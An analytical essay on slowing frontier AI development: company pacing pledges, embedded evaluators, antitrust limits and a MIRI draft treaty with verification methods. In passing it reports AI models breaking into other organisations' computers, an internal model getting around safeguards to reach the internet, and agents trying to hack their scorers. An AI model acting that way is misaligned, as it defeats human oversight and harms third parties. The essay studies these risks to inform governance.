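Large banks organise their controls in much the same way. The layers might well have caught some of the summer's failures. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Leaders would find it harder to ignore a board committee that heard such warnings directly, but only if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

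The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI and contains no penalty, and Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The signatories left open turning the measures into law.

### Anthropic's delay and its speed limit

Amodei went further on 30 November, saying that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve their alignment and the security of their weights. Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January, and it said that no incident had caused the delay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models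 until it was better at detecting misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

Anthropic's other new measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and to let an agency extend it substantially. The wait is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) explains that it would also give human researchers time to study the new model before it was used for further research.

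A fixed wait between models matters more as AI speeds up the work of building the next model. Suppose the first model takes six months to build, and each later model takes half as long as the one before because its predecessor is a better researcher. Ten models would take about 12 months. A 14-day wait between models would add about four months, and a 90-day wait would add more than two years.

This exaggerates the effect, because research would continue during each wait with the help of older models. In Lifland's more detailed model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept to it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.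 These are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. In practice, a company might make a series of small improvements and decide that none counted as a significantly more capable model.

The six-week delay has even less effect in Lifland's model, putting off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks finding better methods and then apply them all to the delayed AI model.

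Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may lose customers if it goes six weeks without a new model, which makes the delay a serious signal to its rivals, but it gives the world hardly any extra time. Pacing would need measures many times as strong to give safety researchers another year or two.

It's also hard for outsiders to tell how much of the delay is real. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be using its compute for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would blow the whistle if the pause was a cover for racing. That is plausible, since hundreds of Anthropic's employees have publicly asked for ways to slow down, but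 it would be better to have someone whose job was to check whether the pause was real.

### What did the rivals do?

OpenAI has done the most in response. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Unlike Anthropic's, this delay followed an incident. On 18 November OpenAI published a framework for managing a frontier model's safety throughout its life. According to InfoQ, a footnote in Amodei's second essay acknowledges that OpenAI had begun in the summer to assess the risks of internal training and deployment. So the two companies do seem to be pushing each other towards safer practices, as Amodei's "Race to the Top" would predict.

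Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Anthropic's wait slows development, whereas OpenAI's limit would cap how capable anyone's superintelligence could become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limit would change over time and that companies would need safeguards in place before each increase.

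OpenAI's idea could do more than a waiting period, but it needs an agreed measure of how much smarter than people a model is. Pachocki suggested pretraining loss as a common measure, but it misses much of what makes recent models capable. Getting everyone to agree on a limit would be even harder. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman presented three of the industry's pacing proposals to his staff, and predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how difficult this is.

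The other companies have done little beyond making statements. Google, Meta and Musk's company signed the accord, which doesn't require them to slow down. A day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models. If Google is using its newest models for self-improvement without waiting first, its position improves a little every day that Anthropic waits.

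### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to tell companies whether rivals are keeping their promises. Amodei offered them desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find. With this access, an evaluator could see things nobody could learn from outside, such as which models Anthropic's researchers were using during the 14 days.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had begun working this way. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask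 assessors to delay publication.

Some redaction is unavoidable, since a full account of how a company speeds up its research would help its rivals do the same. But the most useful evidence for judging a company's pace is often also the most commercially sensitive. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, so the public largely had to take the conclusion on trust.

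Delays could be a bigger problem than redactions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, rivals may keep to a slower pace only if they find out quickly when one of them races in secret. If a report comes out three months late, they might learn about a lead only when they can no longer close it. Evaluators could avoid this by promptly publishing a short statement on whether a company had stayed within its limits, and publishing the details later.

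Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose huge fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the employees working beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Enron's with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved the energy company's misleading accounts. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

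METR has published findings that must have been unwelcome to the companies it evaluates, including its judgement that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the company's warning threshold for automated research. This suggests that the companies don't simply control METR, but Karpf is right that they have the power. If a company ended the arrangement after an embarrassing report, METR could do little except complain publicly. Amodei's proposed law would fix part of this by making access compulsory, and it would let the government block training runs or releases that were too dangerous. Paying evaluators through a government levy on all frontier companies would also make METR less dependent on any one of them.

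### Is it legal for rivals to agree to slow down?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. If three companies agreed not to release better models before June, their customers would have less to choose from, and the companies could keep charging for the old ones. Such an agreement would look a lot like a cartel, and it might be one, since in Gan's model the ideal common pace is the one that earns the racing labs the highest joint profits.

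Good intentions don't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are left to Congress.

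A company may still slow down by itself, and American law generally lets a rival decide independently to copy it. This is one reason pacing has developed through essays that chief executives publish for each other to read. Copying works for simple measures, such as admitting evaluators, but much less well for a joint limit, because the companies would have to discuss their training plans, agree on a number and decide what to do about cheating.

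In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation, such as joint safety tests. Lawfare makes a similar argument and treats a coordinated pause as the hardest case. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would permit the companies' talks without requiring the government to join them. A promise from the current administration not to prosecute might not be enough, because customers and state governments can bring antitrust cases too.

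A US antitrust waiver wouldn't protect the companies in Europe. Constantin reports that the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions from competition law in 2004, and that its only safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

*Coordinated Pausing*, an early proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes four ways to organise a pause after a model shows dangerous abilities. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or agree in advance to pause together. They could all hire the same auditor and pause if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require them to test their models and pause. Antitrust law is a serious obstacle to the agreements, even with a shared auditor, because the companies would still be agreeing to stop. A legal requirement avoids this problem because the companies would be obeying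 the law, not making a deal with each other.

### Can it last without penalties?

Karpf thinks Amodei is probably sincere, but objects that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public, and it wanted the government to require tests it already ran. Many people online were harsher. InfoQ quotes one user who hoped Google would crush both Anthropic and OpenAI, and another who thought OpenAI wanted everyone to slow down so that its own models would look less bad.

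This was a stronger objection in September than it is now. Anthropic has since delayed a model, moved some of its best capabilities researchers to other work, and asked for a law that would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs. The costs may still be modest. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news. This is weak evidence, but investors evidently didn't think the delay would ruin the company. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 days it recommended as a sign of commercial and investor pressure.

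Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic tries to pull its rivals towards better safety by staying at the front, which also pulls them towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a company can set an example from second place, though he thinks this works less well. The trade-off may be worthwhile if Anthropic's safety standards are good enough, but Mowshowitz thinks they are still woefully inadequate and that copying them won't keep its rivals safe.

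Even a sincere company has little reason to slow down much on its own. RogerDearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that Anthropic sees about an 80% chance of a good outcome if it builds powerful AI quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. Anthropic would then expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. But each company may trust itself more than the others, and then they all keep going, even if they all think a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%.

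A penalty would change this calculation, because a company that breaks its word now risks only embarrassment and some unhappy staff. Amodei's proposed law would make most of the voluntary measures mandatory. He wants states to be able to set stricter rules, and he doesn't want compliance alone to shield companies from liability for harm. Lifland supports much of this but would limit the pace of development differently. Amodei would hold a model back when its abilities exceeded its safeguards, which requires somebody to judge both. Lifland would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure.

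An American law still couldn't bind Chinese developers, and Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If the Chinese companies kept going at full speed, an American slowdown could delay any given level of AI by at most about the length of that lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, so an American slowdown alone might barely reach the lower end of that range. Lifland wants many years, which would require China to slow down too.

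## What would an international agreement to hold back contain, and could it be checked?

For China and the United States to slow down together, each would need ways to check that the other wasn't building superintelligence in secret.

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI wrote the most detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. They want to halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary, while people keep using existing AI. They accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

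### What the draft would do

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. These two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would coordinate inspections and update the rules. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

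The main limits are on how much computation can be used to train a model. The drafters would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training them.

- Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the training in writing.
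- Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, apart from exemptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

These limits are low. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times the maximum, and by mid-2025 50 to 100 models already exceeded the limit. The coalition couldn't recall the ones with public weights, so the draft would forbid anyone to use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

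To enforce the limits, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every set of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility that its government had declared. The owners could keep the chips and continue running existing models under inspection. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them.

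The draft would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to train one model across many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing diseases, could continue.

If a country broke the rules, the others would normally start with sanctions or visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its projects, seize its chips or bomb a data centre. Members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. This arrangement is close to the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed, but with written rules about when a country may carry it out.

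The drafters acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, everyone would go without some useful AI, and inspectors might leak secrets. They also accept that governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers, though they think a race to superintelligence would endanger freedom more.

### Following a secret training run

Suppose a member government cheats by training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit and roughly the scale of GPT-4. The other members' chances of catching it depend on how many chips it uses. The table assumes, as the drafters do, that each H100 performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. The last column simplifies the drafters' judgement of how well satellites and power monitoring would work for foreign inspectors.

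| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | Could others spot the site from outside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | Probably |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | Perhaps, by satellite |
| 100 | 4 months | 3 years | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | No |

The government might well choose 1,000 chips, which are fairly easy to hide and fast enough to be useful. Inspectors following new chips from the factory would probably notice if it diverted any, so it would do better to use old chips that it had never declared. The drafters estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so the Chinese government could keep 1,000 of them without leaving a gap in the official sales records. The American government could try hiding its training run in a military or intelligence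 data centre, where the draft would give foreign inspectors less access.

The building probably wouldn't reveal the project, because a thousand H100s use about 700 kilowatts, plus cooling, and many factories use that much. The local police wouldn't help expose it either, because they work for the government that is breaking the agreement.

The people involved are a bigger risk to the project's secrecy. Other members could interview researchers who used to work on frontier models and check where they work now. They would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. If 50 people knew about the project and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. With 200 people, it would be about 98%. These figures are probably too high, because a real government would choose loyal people and watch them closely. The Soviet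 Union hid a much larger biological weapons programme for years.

If somebody does talk, another member could ask for a "challenge inspection", and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Officials could watch the site in the meantime and search vehicles leaving it, so removing 1,000 chips would be hard.

But the whole council has to approve an inspection, and its first two members, China and the United States, are the countries most likely to be suspected. Either could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look like an admission of guilt, but the other country would then have to choose between doing nothing and imposing sanctions, or even attacking, on the word of one informant. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this procedure, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it.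 An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or at least one that stopped a suspected country from voting.

The cheating government could also hide the work in a declared data centre. If the centre had 100,000 chips, the work would need only 1% of them. The government wouldn't have to smuggle anything or construct a new building, and the staff might believe they were serving customers. Inspectors would have to work out what the chips were doing.

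None of these checks would stop a government that cheated openly. With 100,000 chips, it could reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, in 12 days. On-site inspectors could raise the alarm at once, but sanctions take much longer than that to work. The drafters mention stronger protections, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently disable each other's chips. They left these out of the text to keep it simple, and perhaps also because few military leaders would want such switches.

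### Which checks exist now?

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, concluded that countries couldn't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres. In one scheme, governments would install simple monitoring devices in data centres and build a separate data centre that both sides inspect and trust. The trusted centre could check samples of the monitored work and report only whether they broke the rules, so neither side would have to show the other its models.

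According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the operator claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre. The paper describes six largely independent ways to do this, so that a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another.

| Method | How it would work | Is it ready? |
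| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Each chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Some versions are common, but a government could probably get round them |
| Network taps | A device copies the data passing between chips, for comparison with the declared work | No |
| Sensors | Meters measure power and other signals, and trusted chips repeat some of the declared work | No |
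| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Yes |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Mostly |
| Intelligence | Countries use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Yes, but it is hard to prove the findings to others |

Inspectors could check declared training by repeating parts of it. The developer would regularly save a copy of the model's weights and record which data it had used since the last copy. Inspectors would pick two consecutive copies at random, train the first on the data recorded between them, and check whether the result matches the second.

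This would show that the declared training happened, but it would not rule out undeclared work. Inspectors would therefore also compare the declared work with the total computing estimated from the meters. The comparison has to be extremely accurate, because in a data centre with 100,000 chips, an error of 1% is enough to hide 1,000 chips, which could pass the 10²⁴ limit in 12 days.

A cruder method is to connect the chips with slow cables. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so slow connections would allow a chatbot to work but prevent large-scale training. This method would fail if someone learned to train models with much less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft restricts research into this.

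The technology has advanced since 2025, but not very far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still rated the methods for proving how a model was trained as needing research and development. It found no prototype of a system that would require several countries to approve a training run before it could start. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device to record all the traffic in and out of a group of chips, but the device is so far only an outline design. In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) went further by measuring the electric current in a real Nvidia H200 chip, including while it ran training hidden among declared work for customers. But this was a test of one chip in a cooperative laboratory, and inspectors would need to check whole data centres whose owners may be trying to deceive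 them.

Baker and colleagues also set out to detect projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The imagined run with 1,000 chips is smaller than that, and one with a few hundred would be even harder to find. The reports' optimistic conclusions aren't entirely independent, since Scher contributed to both Harack and colleagues' report and MIRI's draft.

If a halt began tomorrow, inspectors would have to rely mainly on people, satellites and their own presence in data centres. The drafters accept that operators might have to switch off chips until better ways of checking were ready. AI's users would then put enormous pressure on governments to accept weaker checks instead.

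### Could the limits keep up with research?

The coalition would have to keep lowering its limits as training methods improved. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls to a third every year, as the drafters assume, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years it would be less than one chip, and the coalition would have to monitor ordinary computers. A single invention can also bring more than a year's reduction at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

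That is why the draft restricts research as well as training. The restrictions on research would be hard to check, because someone looking for a better algorithm may need only a few colleagues and an ordinary computer. The draft suggests that focusing on the researchers could make this manageable, since it estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. The coalition could pay some of them to do safer work, as governments did for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in medium-sized training runs, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

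In the United States the ban might also be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing what it said was the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The government then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether it may treat such ideas as secret from the moment somebody thinks of them.

A research ban wouldn't have to be perfect to help. Ideas that improve small models often fail on large ones, so researchers who couldn't legally train a large model would struggle to find out which of their ideas worked at that scale. A ban that most people obeyed could slow progress from a threefold improvement a year to much less, which would give the coalition longer to adjust its limits.

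But the limits in the 2025 draft would no longer be enough. The draft said that existing models didn't obviously seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence simply by running. It warned that if such models appeared, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which is much harder to check. METR now thinks that AI has probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. An agreement signed today would therefore have to stop people from using existing models for forbidden research. An inspector may not be able to tell whether a chip is being used to help a student with algebra or to invent a better way to train AI. This is a good argument for acting soon, as the draft says.

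### What about countries that stay outside?

A pause by the United States alone would help only until Chinese companies caught up. The drafters estimate that if China paused too, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. An agreement between the two countries would therefore achieve quite a lot even before anyone else joined.

MIRI would make the agreement last by denying advanced chips to countries outside the coalition. If the coalition included the countries that control the supply chain, outsiders couldn't easily make these chips, and the ones they already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, while outsiders might no longer be able to sell AI services to members.

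Researchers are harder to control than chips, because a company could move its best people to a country that hadn't signed. Under the draft, a member's citizens and companies couldn't fund, teach or otherwise help forbidden research anywhere. The coalition would discourage researchers from travelling to countries that hadn't signed and might arrest those who broke the rules abroad. A member government might also secretly pay for research in a country without inspections.

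The threat of force is weaker against countries outside the agreement than it appears. They would not have joined members in promising not to treat an attack on an illegal project as aggression, and the coalition might not dare to attack a country with nuclear weapons. Denying outsiders chips would be much safer, but that works only if the coalition starts early and research elsewhere doesn't make it possible to build superintelligence with a small number of chips.

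### When should the limits end?

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods work, and misuse is under control. Each council member could veto a change, so either the United States or China could keep the halt in place after the other thought it was no longer necessary.

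Finke recommends a five-year agreement. A new organisation would spend those years working out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on its proposals, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

An agreement to hold back could set a condition for lifting its limits. A fixed date is easy to verify, but it doesn't show whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. A period without accidents seems better, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause an accident. Safe behaviour by weak models isn't enough either, because stronger models could still be unsafe.

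Progress in safety research is the most relevant condition, but it is hard to measure. In one test that Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and nobody found a method that worked in all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded within five days. Relaxing the limits after the first result would have been too early.

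The two proposals also differ on how a country could leave. Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice, because he worries that an outsider might suddenly catch up. One frontier data centre took only about four months to build, so a longer notice period might keep members bound while the outsider overtook them. MIRI's drafters worry more about the country that leaves. They would require a year's notice, during which the country would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment. Other members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

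A government that isn't sure about the danger would find Finke's version much easier to sign. But one stubborn member could wait out the five years and let the agreement end, even if nobody yet knew how to build superintelligence safely. If the problem takes decades to solve, as MIRI expects, a five-year agreement would help only if members kept renewing it.

### Agreements that ask for less

Countries could agree in advance on what would make them slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a list of shared warning signs, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself or getting better at manipulating its tests. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was developing faster than the safeguards, each side would stop certain kinds of development. Wagman, who used to work on international rules against money laundering, thinks this is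 more realistic than negotiating a permanent limit on how fast AI is developed. The U.S. and Chinese governments disagree about censorship and military power, but neither would benefit from losing control of its own AI.

Both sides could easily sign such an agreement and then argue about whether the time to stop had come. Several of the signs had arguably already appeared when Wagman wrote, since OpenAI's agents had tried to hack the system that scored them. The agreement would need numerical limits, such as the share of research that AI may do before both sides have to stop. It would also need evaluators inside Chinese and American companies, because satellites can't detect a model cheating on a test.

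Lifland's proposal to cap the compute that companies use for AI research could also be the basis of an agreement. Companies could keep selling their existing models and use the rest of their chips to run them. A cap would cost much less than a halt and would slow research directly. But inspectors would have to tell research from ordinary use, and the cap would have to fall over time as research became more efficient.

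Both proposals would be easier to accept than MIRI's halt, but they would still need verification. An agreement that only slows progress can tolerate some cheating, because a small secret project wouldn't gain much on rivals that were still advancing. Under a complete halt, even a slow secret project would eventually take the lead.

### Would China and the United States agree?

*Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that Amodei would support a pause only if it was global and verifiable and included China. On 6 December 2026, he wrote that the chance of China joining was "very low", "but we should try" (AsiaOne, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He had rejected a pause in his essays, so he seems to have moved closer to the people who want a halt, at least in principle.

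Amodei thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic. Democracies would adopt safety rules and use export controls to hold China back. The Chinese government would limit its own AI because it saw AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule. Neither side would have to sign anything or let in the other's inspectors, but the slowdown depends on China choosing to slow down while the United States tries to keep it behind.

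*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries. If they are right, export controls can't both preserve America's lead for good and persuade China to cooperate. The United States would have to offer to relax the controls in return for limits that both sides could check.

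A threat like this could work if China mainly wants to avoid falling further behind. It could also backfire. A government that already suspects the United States of trying to dominate it may respond by making more of its own chips, as China is doing. The threat weakens as Huawei's chips improve. And if each side would hold back only when it trusted the other to do the same, as in a stag hunt, inspections might do more good than pressure.

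The United States and China have already reached one agreement on AI, in 2024, which restricted AI control over nuclear weapons. In September 2026 Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) described AI as the top item on the agenda for the two presidents' coming meeting, because of concern about catastrophic risks. Despite Trump's refusal to work with China on AI safety, the two countries took steps that month towards a hotline for AI incidents. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but it could matter a great deal if a swarm of American AI agents broke into Chinese hospitals and Beijing had an hour to decide whether it was under attack.

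Britain is trying to involve more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would limit training, and a country could promise human oversight while developing AI as fast as before. The independent checks could be more useful if China and the United States let the same people carry them out in both countries.

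The MIRI drafters suggest a gradual sequence, with hotlines and public declarations early on. The United States and China would then exchange confidential annual reports on their most powerful systems and the data centres that run them, and would notify each other before large training runs. They could begin all of this with existing technology while engineers worked on the network taps and sensors that a stricter agreement would need.
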